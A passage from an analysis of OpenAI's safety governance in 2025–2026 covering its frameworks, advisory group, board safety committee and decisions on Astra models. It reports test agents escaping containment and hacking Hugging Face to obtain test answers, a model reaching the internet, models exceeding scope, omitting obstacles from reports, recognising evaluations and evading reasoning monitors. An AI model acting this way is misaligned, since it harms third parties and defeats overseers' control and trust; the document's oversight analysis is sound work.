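OpenAI has since begun covering harmful manipulation again as part of its legal compliance. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, it lists manipulation as a covered risk, but calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. For the risks under that framework, the company also documents why it considers a model acceptable and what might invalidate that reasoning, taking the advisory group's recommendations into account.

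### High and Critical

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

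In biology, a High model could help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon without human help if connected to laboratory equipment. In self-improvement, a High model would have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI would also consider a model Critical if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasted several months.

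OpenAI's 2025 revision made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach. Under the 2023 draft, a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects. A model now qualifies if it can do this in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The strictest rules can therefore apply sooner, so the revision did not loosen every requirement.

The safeguards that OpenAI requires, and when it requires them, differ by category:

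| Level and category | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Strong security controls | Nothing further listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, cybersecurity | Strong security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, AI self-improvement | Strong security controls | Nothing further listed | Only the general duty to minimise the risk |
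| Critical, any category | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard, then apply them | Same | Same |

OpenAI worries about misalignment during internal use because a model that has strong cyber skills and can work alone for long periods might get around the monitoring OpenAI uses to track every other risk.

Most of the rules for High models concern release. OpenAI can finish training a High model with only security controls in place, and in biology its own staff can use the model without the misuse safeguards required for customer access. If forecasts suggest a severe risk, OpenAI picks a checkpoint to assess during training. The 2023 draft also required staff to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

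OpenAI can itself end a halt in development under the Critical rule by specifying a sufficient standard and meeting it. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and management approves them. A halt could still be long and expensive. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with training runs that had not met the new August 2026 requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there". The length of a halt therefore depends on how high management sets the standard.

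### When a rival releases first

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The argument, a form of marginal risk analysis, is that a model adds little risk when other models already pose the same risk. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model may inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers.

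OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the rival's release. It must then assess that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The clause does not specify which body makes these findings. Presumably the advisory group would, since it already assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and management would decide whether to act on them.

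The protection these conditions give depends mostly on the one about overall risk. Requiring OpenAI to have stronger safeguards than a rival is a weak limit when the rival has almost none. Suppose a competitor's filters stop one dangerous request in ten and OpenAI's stop nine. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped two in ten and still be the more careful company. It would then have to explain why a second weakly protected model, with its own very large user base, would not add meaningfully to the danger. That should be hard to argue, but the group would be working with incomplete evidence, because outsiders usually know only what a rival publishes about its safeguards.

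Other companies' models can also influence a decision when OpenAI does not invoke this clause. Whenever the group judges OpenAI's safeguards, it must consider the "baseline risk" from models elsewhere that have crossed the same thresholds. The conditions above, including public acknowledgement, apply when OpenAI adjusts its requirements, but they do not clearly apply when the group finds existing safeguards sufficient partly because the baseline risk has risen. OpenAI could gradually loosen its standards this way without announcing it.

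### Who sits on the group

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the group as "cross-functional", meaning its members come from different parts of the company. Management appoints the members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Under the 2023 draft, management was to consult the board on these appointments, but the 2025 version omits this. The role of chair is meant to rotate, and whoever holds it makes any final decision the group needs, even if members disagree.

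Neither version lists the group's members, gives their number, or reserves a seat for someone outside the company. The group may consult outside experts but does not have to. OpenAI defends the short terms as a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Short terms also let management replace a member whose advice it dislikes without dismissing them, since it can wait a few months and appoint someone else.

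Slightly more is known about the staff who supply the group's evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI was recruiting a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI listed a head of preparedness, separately from its head of safety systems, among those who could propose changes to its governance rules.

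### The dispute over the preparedness team

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, responsibility for biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects passed to senior staff within existing teams. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

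OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

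The two accounts agree that separate leaders handle separate risks, but differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin judged that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI can answer that Jain has that view, since all the leaders report to her, and combining safety work under one executive may make it easier to act on a warning.

OpenAI's 2023 framework made the Preparedness team responsible for the evaluations, forecasts and monthly report, so disbanding the team would have broken the procedure. The 2025 version no longer assigns the reports to a named team, so OpenAI could have disbanded the Preparedness team without breaching the framework.

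The arrangement still affects what the advisory group sees. Some abilities are more dangerous together than apart, such as cyber skill and the capacity to work alone for long periods. Specialists in separate teams could each write a sound report and miss the combined risk. The group would then have to identify it from reports by people who work for the executives it advises.

### Adviser or certifier?

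At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee certifies scaling decisions. The advisory group's finding is an important input, but management can reject it. Management can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". This allows management to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency without waiting for a meeting, but it would also let management release one.

The framework is less clear about what happens when the Safety Advisory Group and management disagree. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and it makes the group responsible for assessing whether it has. If the chief executive released a High model after the group had found its safeguards inadequate, a strict reader would say that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI could reply that management makes all final decisions, including this one.

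Advice can still restrain a chief executive who has to reject it on the record. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Since November 2023, no chief executive of OpenAI can ignore what the staff think. The public learns less than employees do, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major deployment but not the group's recommendation. If management never rejected the group's advice, outsiders could not tell whether the group had persuaded management or had learned to recommend what management would accept.

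A veto alone would not solve this, because members who depend on management for reappointment might hesitate to use it, and management could replace those who did. Longer terms or appointment by the board might do more for the group's independence than a veto would.

OpenAI's answer to the problem is the board, which can reverse management's decisions, including the chief executive's. But the directors can use this power only if they know about a decision they might want to reverse. Under the 2023 draft, they would have received the group's case when management did. The 2025 version does not require anyone to tell them that management has rejected the group's advice. The directors who dismissed Altman had complained that they could not find out what an earlier safety panel had approved. OpenAI could easily prevent a repeat by requiring the group's chair to notify the board's committee before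 any launch that goes against the group's advice.

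## OpenAI's board Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a small group of OpenAI directors who can stop a release that the chief executive has approved. A warning that management had rejected the advisory group's advice would go to this committee. The SSC began in 2024 as an advisory body that included Sam Altman. Its current powers come from a September 2024 board resolution and commitments OpenAI made to two state governments in October 2025.

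### From adviser to overseer

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. OpenAI announced that the committee would have 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In the same announcement, the company said it had recently begun training its next frontier model.

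Six of the committee's nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, and five of those six worked under Altman. Two more outside directors, Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter, soon joined. Nakasone is a retired US Army general. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the safety and robustness of AI models. When Kolter joined, OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

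Altman and the employees left the committee in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and it would receive regular reports on models before and after launch. It had already reviewed the test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month, and the criteria the company used to judge o1 fit for launch.

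The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board". This left it unclear whether the committee's four directors could delay a launch alone or needed the rest of the board, which still included Altman. The company also promised a single safety framework with clear criteria for launches, which the committee would approve. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, management approves changes, so it is unclear what became of that promise.

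### The 2025 restructuring

At the time, OpenAI was planning to separate its business entirely from the nonprofit. On 9 October 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of the plan. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated separately because he supervises charitable assets held in his state.

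Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the Foundation's stake at about 26%, then worth $130 billion, with Microsoft, employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because a special class of shares, Class N, gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them.

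OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day, in return for much the same commitments, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had campaigned against the original plan, called the result a "substantial improvement" on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

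### What the committee can require

The California agreement keeps the SSC as a committee of the Foundation and confirms that it can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. The agreement names only the committee as holding this power, which settles most of the doubt about the full board's role. The committee can use the power even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow a release. If the advisory group and the chief executive both found that Heron, the invented model from the first section, met every requirement in the Preparedness Framework, the committee could still block its release. It could also require a milder safeguard, such as limiting the release to fewer customers at first.

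Under a separate clause, which may matter more, the Foundation and the company were to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. This would be stronger than a power to halt, because a launch could not go ahead until the committee approved it. If the right covered every major release, the committee would share the job of certifying models with the chief executive.

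It is unclear whether the right extends that far. The agreement describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring but does not explain that practice. The Preparedness Framework, which predates the agreement, gives the go/no-go decision to management and treats the committee as a reviewer. But *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Kolter has also mentioned in court a "final review" by the committee. The contract would settle the question, but OpenAI had not published it as of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Nor had it published the board's written consent of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority.

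The agreement also names Kolter as the committee's first chair. The chair must be a director of the Foundation but must not be a director of the company. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they receive. The agreement does not protect Kolter's tenure. Since a board normally chooses the members of its own committees, a majority of the Foundation's directors could presumably replace him.

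### Releases and training runs

No published term expressly lets the committee stop a training run. The strongest measure either state lists is halting a release.

The committee arguably has the power to halt training anyway. Both states describe it as overseeing safety practices in model "development and deployment", and development includes training. Its approval right covers company actions relating to safety and security, and training a model that might reach a Critical threshold looks like one. An order to pause training could also count as a mitigation measure. But the wording "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the upper limit, and the agreement's drafters could have written "development" there but did not. A chief executive who wanted to continue a training run could therefore reasonably argue that the committee lacks the power to stop it.

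The committee can influence training indirectly. It could warn management that it will refuse to release a model trained without certain safeguards, which would make the training run a poor investment. It could also take the matter to the full board, which can reverse management's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. Both are slower than a direct order, and the threat to refuse release would have little effect if OpenAI mainly wanted the model for its own research.

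OpenAI's most damaging decisions in the summer of 2026 concerned a cybersecurity evaluation, not a release. During the evaluation, its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models' agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack. A committee that could only halt releases would have had no decision to make at any of these points. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

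### Only the mission

OpenAI Group has a stricter rule than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also applies to decisions SSC members make in that role.

Under a literal reading of this rule, a director who votes to release a risky model because a delay would cost $1 billion has violated the company's charter. But the rule applies only once someone has classified an issue as one of safety, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which issues count. A decision to release Heron despite a worrying test result is clearly a safety issue, but a decision in January to allow three weeks for testing instead of six might reach the directors as part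 of a product schedule, or not reach them at all.

The mission is also broad enough to support arguments that would otherwise be commercial. A director could sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it needs revenue to do so. It would be hard to prove in court that such a director was actually motivated by the share price. The rule probably protects cautious directors more than it restrains reckless ones, because shareholders would struggle to sue over a delay that the charter allowed or required.

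Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this rule, citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. These incidents give the states a fair reason to ask questions, but they are weak evidence of a breach, because a company can run an evaluation carelessly without any director having weighed profit against safety.

### What the states can enforce

California's agreement requires OpenAI to keep the attorney general informed:

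| Event | What the attorney general receives |
|---|---|
| A material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| The contract on the committee's approval right, or a material amendment to it | A prompt copy |
| A change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California | At least 21 days' written notice, with all material facts, before the Foundation consents |
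| Ordinary business | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year |

Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant governance changes. The regular meetings in California do not have to include anyone from the SSC, so an attorney general who wanted Kolter's view of the company's safety practices would have to ask for it.

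None of these clauses requires a state's consent. The 21 days give California time to object or go to court, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines or other penalties, but the attorney general kept all his existing powers over charities. The agreement applies only to its two parties, the Foundation and the attorney general, so an outsider who thought OpenAI had broken it would have to persuade one of them to act.

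The agreement has no end date and neither party can terminate it alone, but it could still become much weaker. A later attorney general could agree to end it. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. That board could also narrow the committee's authority after giving notice. The states have therefore made it difficult for OpenAI to weaken the committee secretly, but they would probably have to sue to stop an announced change.

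### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation formally controls the company, but nearly the same people govern both. In July 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, had joined both boards that month.

OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the promise, and it left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

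The committee as a whole is less separate from the company than its chair is. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, the other members OpenAI named in 2024, all sit on both boards. If all three still serve on the committee, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano.

OpenAI could reply that this is not new, since a single board governed both the nonprofit and the business before 2025. Shared directors also know the business well, and the mission-only rule binds them on safety issues on either board. They must take annual training on their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

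But the Foundation's strongest power over the company is to replace its directors, and at present nine people would be voting on whether to remove themselves or one another. Directors who have approved a product plan at a company meeting are also unlikely to take a fresh look at it when they meet as the Foundation. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI did not answer when the news site CalMatters asked what would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty.

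### Staff and information

The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that anyone works for them full-time. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations, and had no chief executive as of September. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the California agreement on the nonprofit's behalf.

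Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so he was not necessarily denying that it oversees the company. Still, overseeing safety at OpenAI is a job in itself, since roughly 200 people work on it, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) account of Kolter's testimony.

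The Foundation seems to use less help than it is entitled to. The company must provide, free of charge, the employees, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably requires, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore ask for analysts, but they might be company employees who would later return to jobs under the managers whose work they had checked. Internal auditors of the kind Schuett recommends would avoid this problem, but OpenAI has not announced any for the SSC.

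Staff matter because the committee's rights to information largely let it learn only what other people have noticed and passed on. Company leaders brief it on evaluations. Its chair receives what the company's directors receive, which does not help if the directors have not been told. Before the Hugging Face attack, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but the company did not understand what this meant. Kolter could have received every document sent to the company's board and still missed the problem, while an analyst who worked for the committee and read incident logs would have had a better chance of catching it.

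### The two delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more data before its final review, and waiting for an answer had delayed the release. He said he had met no pushback.

This was sworn evidence from the person best placed to know, and it weakens Weissman's claim, although Weissman made it seven months earlier, when no such evidence was public. It also partly answers the objection from Rosenbacke and colleagues that a stop authority is only a claim until someone has used it.

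Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so it is unclear how strongly they tested the committee's authority. Management could easily accept a week's delay to a minor model, but a three-month delay to a flagship would be expensive. He also spoke of requests, although the committee can give orders. The wording may only reflect courtesy, and a committee that gets its way by asking is working well. But if the committee has only made requests, nobody yet knows how management would respond to an order it disliked.

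The absence of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for what management was willing to give. The frequent requests for data are more encouraging, because they suggest that members read the material closely enough to find gaps.

Сизов reported that Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's security incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety. Directors normally stay silent during an investigation, but this means his public accounts of the committee's work all predate the incidents, which were its hardest test.

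Christiano, the newest member, has been more outspoken. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He hopes to contribute expertise to the committee, whose role he calls "important and challenging", and wants the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, two unnamed delays of unknown length count for little. The board deserves credit for appointing someone with these views, though he has only one vote.

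### A share listing

OpenAI may go public in 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, links the July appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible IPO. Both joined the two main boards, but OpenAI has not announced that either joined the SSC.

A public listing alone would not end the committee's powers, which come from the Foundation's board and the Foundation's contract with the company. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that carry votes on directors, so public investors would not automatically gain a say in who runs the company. The Foundation would have to agree to any simpler structure OpenAI's bankers wanted, and a material cut in its Class N rights would require 21 days' notice to California.

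The greater risk is that a listing would put the same directors under more pressure. The share price would react to each delay within minutes, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would also be directors of the listed company. The mission-only rule requires them to ignore that reaction when they decide on safety. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. A prospectus would normally have to explain who elects the company's directors and might also reveal how much the committee's approval right covers.

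## How OpenAI decided on its Astra models in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, rated a model Critical for the first time, released that model with restricted features, and withheld its planned successor. Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on such matters, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board's committee can step in. OpenAI's announcements explain the decisions in some detail but give very little information about who made them.

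| Decision | Date | Stage affected | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Announced 7 August | Internal work on the model | Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity |
| Two-week pause of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Training | The July breach of Hugging Face, and Astra's abilities |
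| Hold on the largest planned run | Ended 28 August | Training | The same, plus a need for more evidence of alignment |
| Critical rating for Astra, then a restricted release | 1 and 3 September | Development and external deployment | Test results |
| Pause of work on the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use | A model in training reached the internet |
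| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | External deployment | The model did not keep to its instructions well enough |

### The July breach and the approvals before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to find the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

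Several earlier decisions made the breach possible. In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on a group of research models. It tested their hacking skills with fewer safeguards than it puts on the models its customers use. In early July, after agents had crashed an internal server, staff repaired it and resumed the tests. In its account, OpenAI does not say who approved any of these steps.

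OpenAI's written rules may not have required an approval. The Preparedness Framework covers an internal-only agent if the agent substantially advances what OpenAI's systems can do. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, so staff could reasonably have concluded that the framework did not cover it. The Frontier Governance Framework applies OpenAI's risk process to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The July agents did get around oversight, but someone would have had to predict this for the rules to cover the model.

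Both frameworks also treat tests as evidence for later decisions. OpenAI reduced the safeguards to learn what the models could really do, which is sensible as long as the test environment contains the models. It had checked that environment beforehand, but it had not extended its software for monitoring models' reasoning, which it used elsewhere, to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

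Resuming the tests in July is harder to defend, because by then the company had evidence of trouble. The team that noticed the agents' messages in May had also seen unauthorised internet access, but the leaders who handled the July server problem did not know about the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were vague about this.

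OpenAI's post does not mention the advisory group, so it would be unfair to blame the breach on the group's judgement. More likely, staff made these choices below the level at which the framework calls for a review. If the group did approve the tests, that would reflect worse on its judgement but would at least show that such decisions reach it.

### Three holds in August

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Eleven days later, in its post on pacing model development, OpenAI announced the two-week pause of reinforcement learning. It later confirmed that this pause had covered some of Astra's training. The company held back its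 largest planned run for longer.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, monitor more of its models' activity, and raise its alignment requirements. It moved staff onto this work and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, the measures suggest that containing autonomous models may now require substantial computing power and slower training.

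Some of this went beyond what the framework clearly required. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, but on 7 August OpenAI had only concluded that Astra might reach that level. In 2023 the company had described a hypothetical example of stopping work because of a forecast, and here it did something similar with a real and valuable model.

The restart is less well documented. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the largest run was still on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August. That evidence may have been nearly complete by the time of the post, so the two-day gap is little evidence that the decision was rushed. But the restart was also a scaling decision, perhaps the most important of the month, and OpenAI covered it in one sentence on 1 September, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place.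 It did not say who wrote the requirements or who judged that the run met them.

OpenAI's management probably made the decisions about Astra. Amelia Glaese, who told reporters in August that runs could not proceed until they met the requirements, is a vice president. No published term expressly gives the board's committee power over training. The advisory group may have recommended the pauses, but OpenAI's posts of 26 August and 1 September do not mention it.

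### The first Critical model

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model can qualify by exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, during which it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

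This is good evidence, and it led OpenAI to the more burdensome conclusion. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the post describes expert tests on two, so a company that wanted to avoid the label could have asked for more tests first.

OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", as its framework requires. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task in progress and at first limited advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

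The refusal figure means that about one attempt in twelve got past Astra's own training, although separate filters and account checks were also in place. The zero is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if Astra could not tell that it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without showing it. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and still misbehave elsewhere.

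OpenAI was also still rewriting the framework when it made the finding, so it judged Astra against requirements it had written that same summer. No outside standard existed that it could have used instead, but this gave the people who wrote the requirements a great deal of influence over the result.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman presented it to reporters as a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence.

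Presumably the advisory group reviewed Astra and the chief executive or a designee accepted the remaining risk, but the post of 1 September uses only "we" and names no officer, group or committee. The board's committee could have halted the release, and OpenAI may have needed its consent. This was the first release of a Critical model, which would have been a natural occasion to mention any review by the committee.

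### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and reached another company's chatbot. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped its staff from using them. This was the broadest of the 2026 pauses, covering everything except the models customers already had.

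The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI described the restart about three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October).

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. After the July breach, it had cut many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but had kept some for tasks such as logging and logins. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed these weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. It also reported that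 no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

The September incident reflects badly on the decision of 28 August. Someone accepted OpenAI's new isolation that day as good enough for its largest run, and 23 days later a model, which may or may not have come from that run, got through it. OpenAI had also attacked its own research environments in August, but that effort evidently missed weaknesses that the later one found.

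OpenAI responded much faster in September than in July. In July, agents were inside another company's systems for days before OpenAI realized they came from its own tests. In September, it appears to have begun the pause on the day of the incident. OpenAI had changed the default for on-call staff in August, having previously required a reason to stop after a warning. It now expects them to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

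OpenAI later built a central system called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, ITHome reports. It does not rely on each research team having its own shutdown method. These changes give on-call staff a real power to refuse, at least for a few hours. Over weeks, the power to restart matters more, and news reports attribute the 1 October restart only to the company, not to a person or body within it.

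### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back in late September because the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes that explanation but does not name who made the decision. The decision seems to have affected only the flagship. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) compares a newer model's price with that of GPT-6.1 Sol, the lighter model in the same family, which suggests that OpenAI sold Sol.

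GPT-6.1 Astra never came out. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after withholding it.

On most alignment tests, the new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which customers had been using since September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in early tests it was easier to trick into breaking its rules. Honest reporting to the user was also one of the two areas where OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 Astra inadequate. According to Infobae, OpenAI tightened the limits on what GPT-6.2 Astra would help with and said it was investigating the omissions.

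GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse on this point, and OpenAI may have had good reason to accept the smaller problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. The explanation Bloomberg quotes includes no scores, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed or whether the standard changed. If the advisory group compared the two models, its recommendation would show which, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the group's recommendations.

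GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The 2025 framework requires little in that category beyond strong security, but before letting more of its staff use the model for programming, OpenAI also tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room. This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI adding safeguards for internal deployment.

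Those safeguards rely heavily on monitoring what a model writes as it reasons. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests. He expects the monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that it could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. If he is right, future reviewers will have less of the kind of evidence OpenAI based its decisions on in 2026.

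### Safety cases and staged reviews

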